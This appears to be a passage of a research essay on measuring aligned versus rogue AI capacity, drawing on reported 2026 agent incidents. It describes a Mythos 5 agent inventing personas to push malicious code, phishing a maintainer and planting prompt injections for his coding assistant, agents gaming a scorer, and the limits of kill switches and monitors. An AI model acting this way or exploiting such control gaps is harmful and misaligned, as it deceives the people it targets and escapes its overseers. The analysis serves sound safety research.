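AISI's agents did less damage, and one of their attacks depended on a single person's decision. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, for which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17, so Mythos 5 must have accounted for the other nine runs. That is 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't independent, though, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

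Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the test involved more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. Even if all 122 agents had run at the same time, each on its own eight-chip server, they would have used 976 H100e, about 0.006% of the world total.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people to win the maintainer over. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited it to look harmless. It also considered starting again under a new name.

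The challenger was Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he warned the maintainer but then began to doubt himself, because two accounts argued against him and he didn't realise that an AI was behind both. He ran the code in an isolated environment and evaluated it with help from Claude, which is from the same model family as the attacker. This confirmed that the code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request.

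Neither the student nor the maintainer needed to match Mythos 5 at hacking. The maintainer could refuse the change, and the agent tried but failed to get around that refusal. It also sent the maintainer malicious emails to get the credentials to approve the change itself, and planted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. If those instructions had worked, the attacker would have gained access through an assistant trusted with the code.

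AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A persistent agent could also try many projects until one maintainer made a mistake. Requiring a second reviewer would make that much harder, but it would help less if both reviewers were hearing from the same persuasive agent.

On the morning of July 28, a security system detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI staff ended the wider activity by terminating every run within an hour. The activity had continued since July 25 because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

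### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some defenders also got access to strong AI before most attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for important software, through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to everyone. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project found over 10,000 serious flaws in its first month and later added about 150 organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar aim.

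Early access can turn a temporary lead in capability into lasting protection, but only if somebody repairs the flaws before attackers find them. Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have been slow. The May figures below come from Anthropic, as quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's public ledger, and the totals for flaws found and reported are calculated from VulnCheck's percentages and counts.

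| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | Five months into the project |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 23,019 | About 26,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Confirmed fixed | 97 | 202 |
| Fixed, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 8% |

Confirmed fixes rose by 105 in roughly three and a half months, or about 30 a month. At that rate, maintainers would take nearly six years to fix the 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not yet confirmed as fixed. They seem to start with the most serious flaws. They had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious reported flaws, or 14%, by May, according to figures from Anthropic quoted by longform.social. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

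Capability without positional control explains only part of the table. Anthropic's model can find a flaw, but only a maintainer can change the official code, which explains the gap between 2,545 and 202. The much larger gap between 26,000 and 2,545 arises before any maintainer hears about a flaw, because people must first check that each finding is real and write it up. Anthropic says the limit is human capacity to sort, report and repair flaws. More compute would help with that only if people let AI do more of the checking and repair.

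The open-source ledger also leaves out partners such as Apple and Google, which search code they own. They have both the model and the authority to make repairs, so they may have fixed a much higher proportion of their flaws.

The data also make the record look better or worse than it is in other ways. Some findings are wrong, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the 2,545 reports. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without announcing it. By custom, people who find a flaw usually keep it private for up to 90 days. Anthropic points out that public disclosures therefore lag behind what its models can find.

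Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he finds something "fishy" about the data, objects that Anthropic won't release the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the other models, attackers could use them to find many of the same flaws, and the partners' head start is shorter than it looks. The list of unrepaired flaws has also become a critical position, because anyone who stole it would have what Mythos found without needing access to the model.

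### The attacks compared

The compute figures in this table are the generous estimates from above, with eight chips for every agent:

| Attack | Share of world compute | Capability | Position reached | Who stopped it, and from where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.06% | Attackers near the frontier, defenders limited to a weaker model | Administrator access to several clusters | Hugging Face, as operator of its systems, after many runs had ended; later OpenAI, as operator of the agents |
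| Anthropic's tests | Under 0.0001% per run | Attackers capable, but basic techniques were enough | Company databases and a public software registry | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself; two victims noticed nothing |
| AISI's tests | 0.006% | Attackers probably far better at hacking than the people they targeted | None of importance; the main attack failed | A maintainer with a veto, warned by a student; AISI, as operator of the agents |

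Compute share would have predicted none of these results. Capability mattered a lot at Hugging Face, where the agents discovered new flaws, and much less in Anthropic's incidents. The people who ended attacks mostly did so by controlling an account, a machine or a decision, but OpenAI's delay shows that people can have such control for weeks without using it.

There are only a few cases, however, and all come from tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. The table also leaves out any attack that nobody has noticed, so it probably makes defenders look more successful than they are.

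Most importantly, no attacker was trying to take over. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The OpenAI agents did tamper with their own records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they did so to fool the automated scorer rather than the people in charge. Even so, one of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. An AI that wanted lasting control would have had good reason to stay hidden inside Hugging Face and secure another place to run before its test ended.

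## Which measure matters for threats other than cyberattack?

In most of the cyber incidents of 2026, whoever controlled an account or machine could end the attack after noticing it, but nobody can switch off a virus that is spreading from person to person. To find the right measure for another kind of threat, one has to work out what limits each step of the defence.

### Biological attack

A rogue AI might design a dangerous pathogen and recruit or trick people into making it. Defenders get their first chance to stop the attack when somebody orders the ingredients, because companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. This screening takes very little AI. If the attack goes ahead, defenders have to detect the outbreak, identify the cause, and then design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Until then, people have to rely on masks, clean air and staying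 apart.

AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose detection takes 20 days, design 5, testing 90, and manufacture and delivery 180, for a total of 295 days. AI that designs vaccines ten times faster saves four and a half days, while doubling the capacity to make and deliver them saves 90. Earlier detection also helps because fewer people are infected when the response begins. If infections double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days sooner cuts that number to an eighth. AI can analyse samples quickly, but only where somebody has collected them.

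The limits on protective equipment are even simpler. A country with 50 million people and 5 million good masks can equip only a tenth of its population, whether aligned AI has 50% of the world's compute or 99%. The air filters Buterin proposed work against a disease nobody has identified yet, but somebody has to install them before the attack.

Capability matters more before an attack, when it affects how many people could carry one out. The best public evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 frontier models without safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks,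 compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

The AI group did get further through most of the steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best models already beat experts on written biology tests, so a capability share based on those tests would have greatly overstated how much AI helped these novices. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, and developers have since released much stronger models.

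AI could eventually speed up the slow steps too. If it could predict side effects well enough to shorten testing, or run automated vaccine factories, a lead in capability would save months instead of days. Defenders would still need to have the factories in place before the outbreak began.

### Mass persuasion

To counter a persuasion campaign, defenders have to notice it, then either cut off its access to people or reach the same people with a better case. Much of the concern about such campaigns is over how persuasive AI has become, which is a matter of capability.

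Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having people discuss political issues by text with either an AI or a human. The humans included professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, and the AI changed people's views more than any of these groups did. In the conversations the researchers later followed up, AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Each person could donate from a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a fundraiser.

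AI's advantage of 12.9 to 7.3 is large for a single conversation, but human persuaders could cancel it out by reaching 1.8 times as many people. Differences in reach are often much greater. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more in mass persuasion. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A rogue AI would therefore have to keep reaching people, or reach them just before they voted.

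Compute would hardly limit such a campaign. The AI's replies averaged 294 words over six or seven turns, or roughly 2,500 tokens per conversation. On the earlier assumptions for GPT-5, 440 H100e could produce the text for 10 million conversations in a day, for about $21,000 in rent. Even if the real cost were 100 times higher, a wealthy campaign could afford it. People's attention is much scarcer than chips, since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and 10 million people would have to spend a total of 2.3 million hours.

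Access to that attention usually depends on another company, such as a social network or messaging service. These companies can require users to verify their identity and remove accounts that fail. They might also be able to make an AI less persuasive without banning it. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. One experiment can't show that a similar limit would work on a real platform, where the operator would first have to identify the AI accounts.

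The company that supplies an AI assistant has another kind of control, because it can decide which positions the assistant will argue for. If hundreds of millions of people discuss politics with one company's model, a rogue version of that model already has an audience, and no social network can block its messages. In that case, share of conversations would be a better measure than share of compute.

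The experiments did not test whether an aligned AI could reverse a rogue AI's persuasion, because each conversation had only one persuader. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and people were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. These results suggest that an aligned AI that sticks to the truth would need to find as many true claims as its opponent could invent.

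Reach matters much less when the attacker needs to persuade only a few people. An AI seeking an auditor's approval or an engineer's password may already talk to that person every day, so a small improvement in persuasiveness could decide the outcome. As with the malicious GitHub request, a second reviewer who doesn't hear from the AI would help.

### A race in research and industry

A rogue AI might also try to outgrow its opponents before confronting them. It would use AI to improve AI, and use the money it earned to buy chips and build factories. Defenders would need to know how fast it was growing, and then either grow as fast or slow it down.

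In such a race, a side's research output is the number of AI researchers it can run multiplied by how much each one achieves, so estimating it requires measuring both compute and capability. Suppose one side has 60% of the compute, or 1.5 times as much as its rival, and gets twice as much research out of each chip. It then does three times as much research as its rival, or 75% of the total.

The share can also change quickly. In this example, aligned AI starts with 90% of all research capacity and triples its capacity every year, while rogue AI starts with 10% and quadruples its own:

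| Year | Aligned capacity | Rogue capacity | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 810 | 160 | 84% |
| 4 | 7,290 | 2,560 | 74% |
| 6 | 65,610 | 40,960 | 62% |
| 8 | 590,490 | 655,360 | 47% |

The two sides reach equal capacity after about 7.6 years, even though the aligned side's capacity has grown more than 4,000-fold by then. Defenders in a race can't predict this from the 90% share at the start, so they also have to measure growth rates.

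If both sides grow at the same steady rate, their shares stay the same. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if the growth rate keeps rising, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose each side's capacity equals 1 divided by the number of years until it would become infinite. A leader with 10 years to go and a follower with 11 have 52% and 48% of their combined capacity. Nine years later, they have one and two years to go, and the leader has 67%. When the leader has a tenth of a year left, it has 92%. Something would stop real growth before capacity became infinite, but by then the follower might have no chance of catching up. A growing lead helps the defence if the leader is aligned.

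Whether AI progress will speed up in this way depends on the strength of the loop in which better AI improves AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each stage of the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They multiply three quantities:

- the long-run return on research, or how much faster AI algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
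- the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability
- the elasticity of AI capability with respect to the efficiency of the algorithms.

If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. That makes the loop around three-fifths as strong as this acceleration requires, although they think it has been getting stronger.

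A company's share can still compound through money. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies. A rogue AI inside a successful company would benefit from this automatically, while one that had escaped would have to find its own customers.

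Compute share alone may be the better measure if experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If good ideas can't replace experiments, cleverer AI researchers with the same chips will soon be waiting for results. The paper cites only one attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute, and it was inconclusive.

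Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the first stage's compute to almost nothing but can't improve the second, training still needs about half as much compute as before, so efficiency can at most double.

Industrial growth may depend on a different kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce goods and services. AI might become extremely good at the first without improving much at the second. A side that won the research race would then still need land, machinery and materials to build factories and power stations, and its rivals might have time to cut off its supply of chips.

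### Seizure of power by force

In March 1973, the coalition of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970. This gain didn't give him command of the armed forces, which overthrew him six months later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the coup as an analogy for a sudden AI takeover, and notes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting.

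To stop a coup, somebody has to discover the plot, enough of the people who control weapons have to refuse to join it, and loyal forces have to protect the government. All of this depends on who gives orders to soldiers and police and who obeys them. Even a side's share of the armed forces can be misleading, since a few units in the capital may matter more than a large army at the border.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could reduce the number of people who need to cooperate in a coup. They described three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, somebody could give AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable AI.

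Replacing many people with copies of one model also removes their independence. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to follow an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 11%. If copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all obey or all refuse, the chance is 80%. If five independently trained models each replace two commanders, the chance is 33%.

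The aligned fraction can be misleading when the threat is a coup. A military AI that always does what its commander wants would pass most tests of alignment. If the commander turns against the government, its obedience makes it part of the coup. A country could therefore have 100% of its military AI under reliable control and be in more danger of a coup than one whose soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

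*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether people could still disobey in this way if AI controlled dangerous weapons. It suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, because fully autonomous weapons, which lack human compassion, would be more dangerous than the adversary's officers. Another option is to design AI that can refuse illegal orders, but its commanders would have to trust its judgement about what is illegal. An AI that wrongly refused to stand down would be resisting correction, as a rogue AI does.

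Official promises of human control may not last. China's military newspaper has repeatedly said that machines can sort data and draft options but a human commander has the final authority. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep this promise.

A would-be dictator might also find AI less dependable than Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which isn't a direct reply to their work, argues that AI agents can only simulate loyalty to a nation or party, and that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. That is little reassurance about rogue AI, because people who planned a coup would have to trust their AI to carry it out and would have few loyal humans left to watch it. If the AI had its own aims, it could keep the power it had seized for them.

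Hacking is another way to gain command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that cyberattacks on an automated army could be especially attractive because the attacker can take over the weapons as well as disable them. If an attacker destroys 30 of a country's 100 drone units, the government has 70 left and the attacker has none. If the attacker captures those 30 instead, it has 30 units against the government's 70, and capturing another 21 would give it a majority.

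The best argument for measuring capability instead of command is that a capable AI might capture command, as it might other critical positions. Today's chain of command may therefore not show who would control the weapons in a crisis. The AI might not even need to issue orders. A February 2026 article from the National Defense University, which educates American officers, argues that military power comes increasingly from structuring choices, for example by filtering information and deciding the order in which options appear. An AI that briefs a general could do this to its own side. But a capable AI still couldn't use the weapons if it had no way to reach them or the people who control them.

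The conclusion also depends on how long the fighting lasts. Command may settle a coup within days. If the first attempt fails and a war follows, both sides will have time to build more weapons, and industrial capacity will matter more.

The confidence ratings in this table are judgements about how well the evidence and arguments support each limiting quantity:

| Threat | Limiting quantity | Confidence |
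|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, before release | Capability available to attackers, and control of key supplies such as synthetic DNA | Moderate; the trial tested only novices with mid-2025 models |
| Biological attack, after release | Detection, vaccine production, protective equipment and time | Fairly high, unless AI greatly shortens testing and manufacture |
| Mass persuasion | Control of channels and access to people's attention | Moderate; lower when the attacker needs only a few people |
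| Race in AI research | Compute multiplied by capability, and the growth rate of both | Moderate; experiments may make compute the tighter limit |
| Race in industrial growth | Factories, energy and materials, as well as AI | Low; it is unclear how far research gains carry over to industry |
| Seizure of power by force | Command of military and police systems | Fairly high for a quick coup, low for a long war |

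## How far can a single fraction mislead?

People can agree on every fact about a world and still report very different fractions of aligned AI. Suppose a world has 100 units of compute and three families of AI, where a family is one model and all its copies:

| Family | Side | Compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aligned | 70 units | 4 hours |
| B | Aligned | 10 units | 16 hours |
| C | Rogue | 20 units | 16 hours |

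The horizons work like METR's, so family A completes a 4-hour task half the time. Customers are using 95% of the aligned compute. Defenders hold nine of the world's ten critical positions, and C holds the other.

### One world, seven fractions

| What one counts | Aligned | Rogue | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical positions | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Compute | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Model families | 2 | 1 | 67% |
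| Compute × time horizon | 440 | 320 | 58% |
| Compute running frontier-level models | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Free compute | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Free compute running frontier-level models | 0.5 | 20 | 2% |

The right row depends on the work the defence requires. If defenders mostly need to do short jobs, such as resetting stolen passwords, all of A's copies are useful and compute is a fair measure. If they need to trace an intruder through a network for ten hours, A will usually fail, and only B's 10 units can match C's 20. Multiplying compute by time horizon is a possible compromise, but it assumes that four units running a 4-hour model can do the work of one unit running a 16-hour model, which is often untrue for long tasks.

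The two rows for free compute come closer to measuring available defensive capacity, the part of aligned AI capacity that is free, permitted and able to act against an attack in time. If customers use A and B in proportion to their compute, 3.5 of the 4 free units run A and only half a unit runs B. Even that may overstate available defensive capacity, because a free copy can't defend a network it has no permission to enter.

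The 17% could also be too low. Some customers may be using their copies to defend themselves, and developers could interrupt other customers in an emergency. Developers would need to free a quarter of the aligned compute to match C's 20 units. They still could not match C at the frontier, where B has only 10 units even if it drops every customer. If C is pretending to be an ordinary commercial model, it also has to keep serving its own customers until it attacks. If 95% of its compute were tied up this way, C would have one free unit against the defenders' four.

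The count of critical positions is the most misleading number in the table. C's one position is the server that sends software updates to the other nine, so C can change or disable all of them. Holding 90% of the positions then gives the defenders little control, unless they test each update before they install it.

### When defenders are stronger than the fraction suggests

Suppose instead that rogue AI has 80 units of compute and aligned AI has 20, but all the rogue copies run in data centres whose operator can still switch them off. The aligned share of compute is 20%, yet the operator could end the attack without using any AI.

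OpenAI has built a switch of this kind for its own research. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from a central service called Control Room before the model can answer. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops answering within 35 seconds. For frontier models, a second model monitors training and can trigger the stop itself.

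The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to use the switch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity about three weeks before they stopped the test behind the Hugging Face attack. The switch also can't stop a copy running on somebody else's machines. And if Control Room breaks down or an attacker tampers with it, all requests to the models fail until it recovers. That is safe when the models are rogue, but it would also cut off any aligned models that relied on the service during an attack.

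Rogue copies can also share a weakness. If every copy of C leaves the same trace in network logs, defenders who learn to recognise one copy can find the rest, so a force of 20 units might collapse as quickly as a force of one unit.

### Copies that fail together

Aligned copies can collapse in the same way. Suppose family A has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it unreliable when people ask it to act against another AI. The expected aligned share of compute is

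0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

But the real share is either 80%, if A is sound, or 10%, if it isn't. It can't be 73%, because every copy of A has the same weights.

If A's 70 units ran 70 separately developed models, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the expected share would still be 73%. But the chance that aligned AI had less than half of the compute would fall from one in ten to under one in a billion.

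Building more copies of A doesn't help much. Another 70 units for A would raise the expected share from 73% to 80% but still leave a 10% chance of losing nearly all of it. If B got those 70 units instead, a flaw that stopped A from fighting would leave B with 80 units against C's 20.

Suspicion can do as much damage as a real flaw. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI halted training for the second time in three months, within hours of disclosing its agents' unexpected behaviour. Pausing training doesn't by itself remove working models from a defence. But if operators suspended A's working copies because they no longer trusted them, the defenders would have only B's 10 units, even if A had no flaw.

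### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Moving compute from A to B is a good precaution only if B doesn't share A's flaw. I know of no measurement of how often separately developed models share hidden alignment flaws. Researchers have found that models very often make the same ordinary mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

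Kohli summarises this as a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent voters who would provide as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The number of independent votes a panel of models is worth depends on the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine models and a ρ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. As k grows, the number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

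Other panels gave broadly similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kind of question. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations that labelled products for online shops were worth about 2.6 votes, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 16 judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth more, at 4.7 votes, so the number depends on the task and the panel.

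The correlation can be even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Better models don't solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate models, which a defence would most like to combine, may therefore add the least to one another.

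Correlated failures greatly weaken layered defences. In the earlier example, 100 positions had two barriers each, every barrier missed one attack in 20, and there was a 78% chance that all the positions held if the barriers failed independently. If the two barriers' failures have a correlation of 0.39, both miss about one attack in 48 instead of one in 400, and the chance that all the positions hold falls to 12%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of this danger when the same models write, defend and test a piece of software, because the tests may miss whatever the models missed when writing it.

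Still, combining models usually helps a little, and sometimes a lot. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and this share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

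A second programming experiment was much more encouraging. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, almost four times as often as expected by chance. Yet combining three programs by vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

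Defenders may be able to choose models that are less likely to fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure any two models' answers shared. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the most similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and the least similar pairs had about half that excess. They didn't test whether a group of models chosen this way performs better.

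These are all mistakes on questions or programs with a known answer. Two models that misread the same sentence needn't have the same hidden aims, so it would be wrong to use 0.39 as the correlation between flaws in A and B. Even copies of one model don't always misbehave together. Most of the agents in the test behind the Hugging Face attack never joined in, though mainly because few of them found the message board. The measurements do show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models will fail at different times.

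### How shares change during a conflict

A fraction describes one moment, and an attack can change it within hours. In the invented world, a fight might go like this:

| Time | Event | Free aligned compute | Rogue compute | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C attacks | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Hour 2 | C hijacks 10 of the units that were serving A's customers | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Day 1 | Developers move half of the remaining aligned compute to defence | 35 | 30 | 54% |
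| Day 3 | Cloud companies expel C from 25 units | 35 | 5 | 88% |

Before the attack, the compute figures suggested an aligned share of 80%. The share is 12% against an attack that achieves its aim in 12 hours and 88% against one that takes a week.

The hijacked units in this example were working for customers, so the loss at first showed up only on C's side. If they had been defending, the free aligned compute would have shrunk at the same time.

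The number of attackers can also grow without any new hardware. According to Ryan Greenblatt's August 2026 summary of the investigation into the OpenAI incident, one agent worked out how to trick Hugging Face's server into sharing files, and hundreds of agents were using the method within hours. A count of rogue agents made that morning would have been wrong by the evening. The agent that set up the message board also passed its work to another agent with a larger budget.

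### Doubt about alignment affects every numerator

To measure compute share, capability share or positional control, someone must first decide which AIs are aligned. The choice of measure determines which AI's alignment matters most. A flaw in A would cut the aligned share of compute from 80% to 10% but leave the frontier-level share at 33%, because A doesn't count towards it. The frontier-level share depends entirely on B, so a flaw in B would reduce it to zero. If A's copies guard all nine of the defenders' positions, a flaw in A could open all nine.

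The 10% chance that A has a flaw is a judgement. An analyst who puts it at 2% will expect an aligned share of 79%, and one who puts it at 30% will expect 59%. More precise data on chips wouldn't narrow the gap between their estimates.

Tests may not settle the disagreement either, because a model can behave differently in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had one goal for catching cases and another for limiting costs, and couldn't meet both. They worked either alone or in a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager and eight programmers.

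Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task in the study, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so the sepsis result doesn't show that stronger models always make worse teams. Srinivasan and colleagues found that copies in a team were less likely to check the finished program for harm and often treated a problem they noticed as somebody else's job.

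Asking the copies to review one another's work didn't reliably fix this. The fix that worked was to give one copy responsibility for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. So the same weights on the same chips may be more or less aligned in practice depending on how people organise them. This means we can't rely on tests of single agents when a defence is made up of large teams of them.

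Adding alignment techniques helps only if the techniques fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) therefore compares seven techniques against seven ways they might fail. If systems A and B each have a 10% chance of failing, and both were trained with methods that break down in the same situation, an analyst should put the chance of losing both close to 10%. If their flaws are independent, the chance is 1%.

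### What an estimate should report

Because different threats have different limits, as the previous section found, an estimate should name one threat and then give five things:

- the capability needed to stop it, preferably as a task and the time a skilled person would take
- the available defensive capacity at that level, compared with what the attacker can use
- the critical positions that defenders hold, and any position that could override them
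- the speed of response, compared with the time the attack needs
- the chance that much of the defence fails at once.

In one such estimate for the invented world, C breaks into a power company. In a second, it uses fake accounts on a social network to influence an election three weeks away.

| | Break-in at a power company | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Tracing an intruder, a 10-hour task | Checking an account, a 10-minute task |
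| Available defensive capacity | 0.5 units, all running B | 4 units, running A or B |
| Positions | Nine of ten, but C controls their updates | The network's account system, with permission to suspend users |
| Speed | Three days to expel C from most of its machines; the attack takes 12 hours | One day to remove an account; the vote is in three weeks |
| Failing together | A flaw in B removes everything | A 10% chance of losing 3.5 of the 4 units |

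Aligned AI has 80% of the compute in both columns, but its defence is close to hopeless against the break-in and probably adequate against the fake accounts.

Some of these entries would be hard to fill in for the real world. Developers don't publish how much compute they could free in a day, and nobody has a full list of critical positions. Exercises could help with the first problem. If a developer practised moving a tenth of its inference compute to defensive work, it would learn how long that takes and how many customers object. Where no data exist, the entry should be a wide range or marked as unknown.

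### The case for keeping one number

People can remember a single fraction and compare it between countries or years, and a government could write it into a law or treaty. Five separate entries give a developer more chances to advertise the flattering ones, and a reader who sees one good entry and four bad ones may not know what to conclude. Researchers can already estimate compute share from chip sales and electricity use, while a full estimate would need data that nobody collects.

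One number is enough when defenders' efforts add up, both sides run similar models and can free up a similar part of their compute, and no single position controls the rest. It can also show a trend when its level is wrong. If rogue AI's measured share of compute rises from 1% to 3% in a year, people should worry whether or not compute is the ideal measure.

Even when those conditions don't hold, a simple test is to calculate the fraction in several ways and see whether the results agree. In the invented world the results range from 2% to 90%, so no single figure is safe to publish. Suppose instead that C had only one unit of compute, a 4-hour horizon and no critical positions. Aligned AI would then have 99% of the compute, 80% of the free compute and all of the frontier-level models. "At least 80%" would be a fair summary if A were certainly sound. But if A has a 10% chance of being flawed,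 aligned AI might have only B's half unit of free compute against C's one unit, so the summary should read "at least 80%, with a 10% chance of 33% or less".
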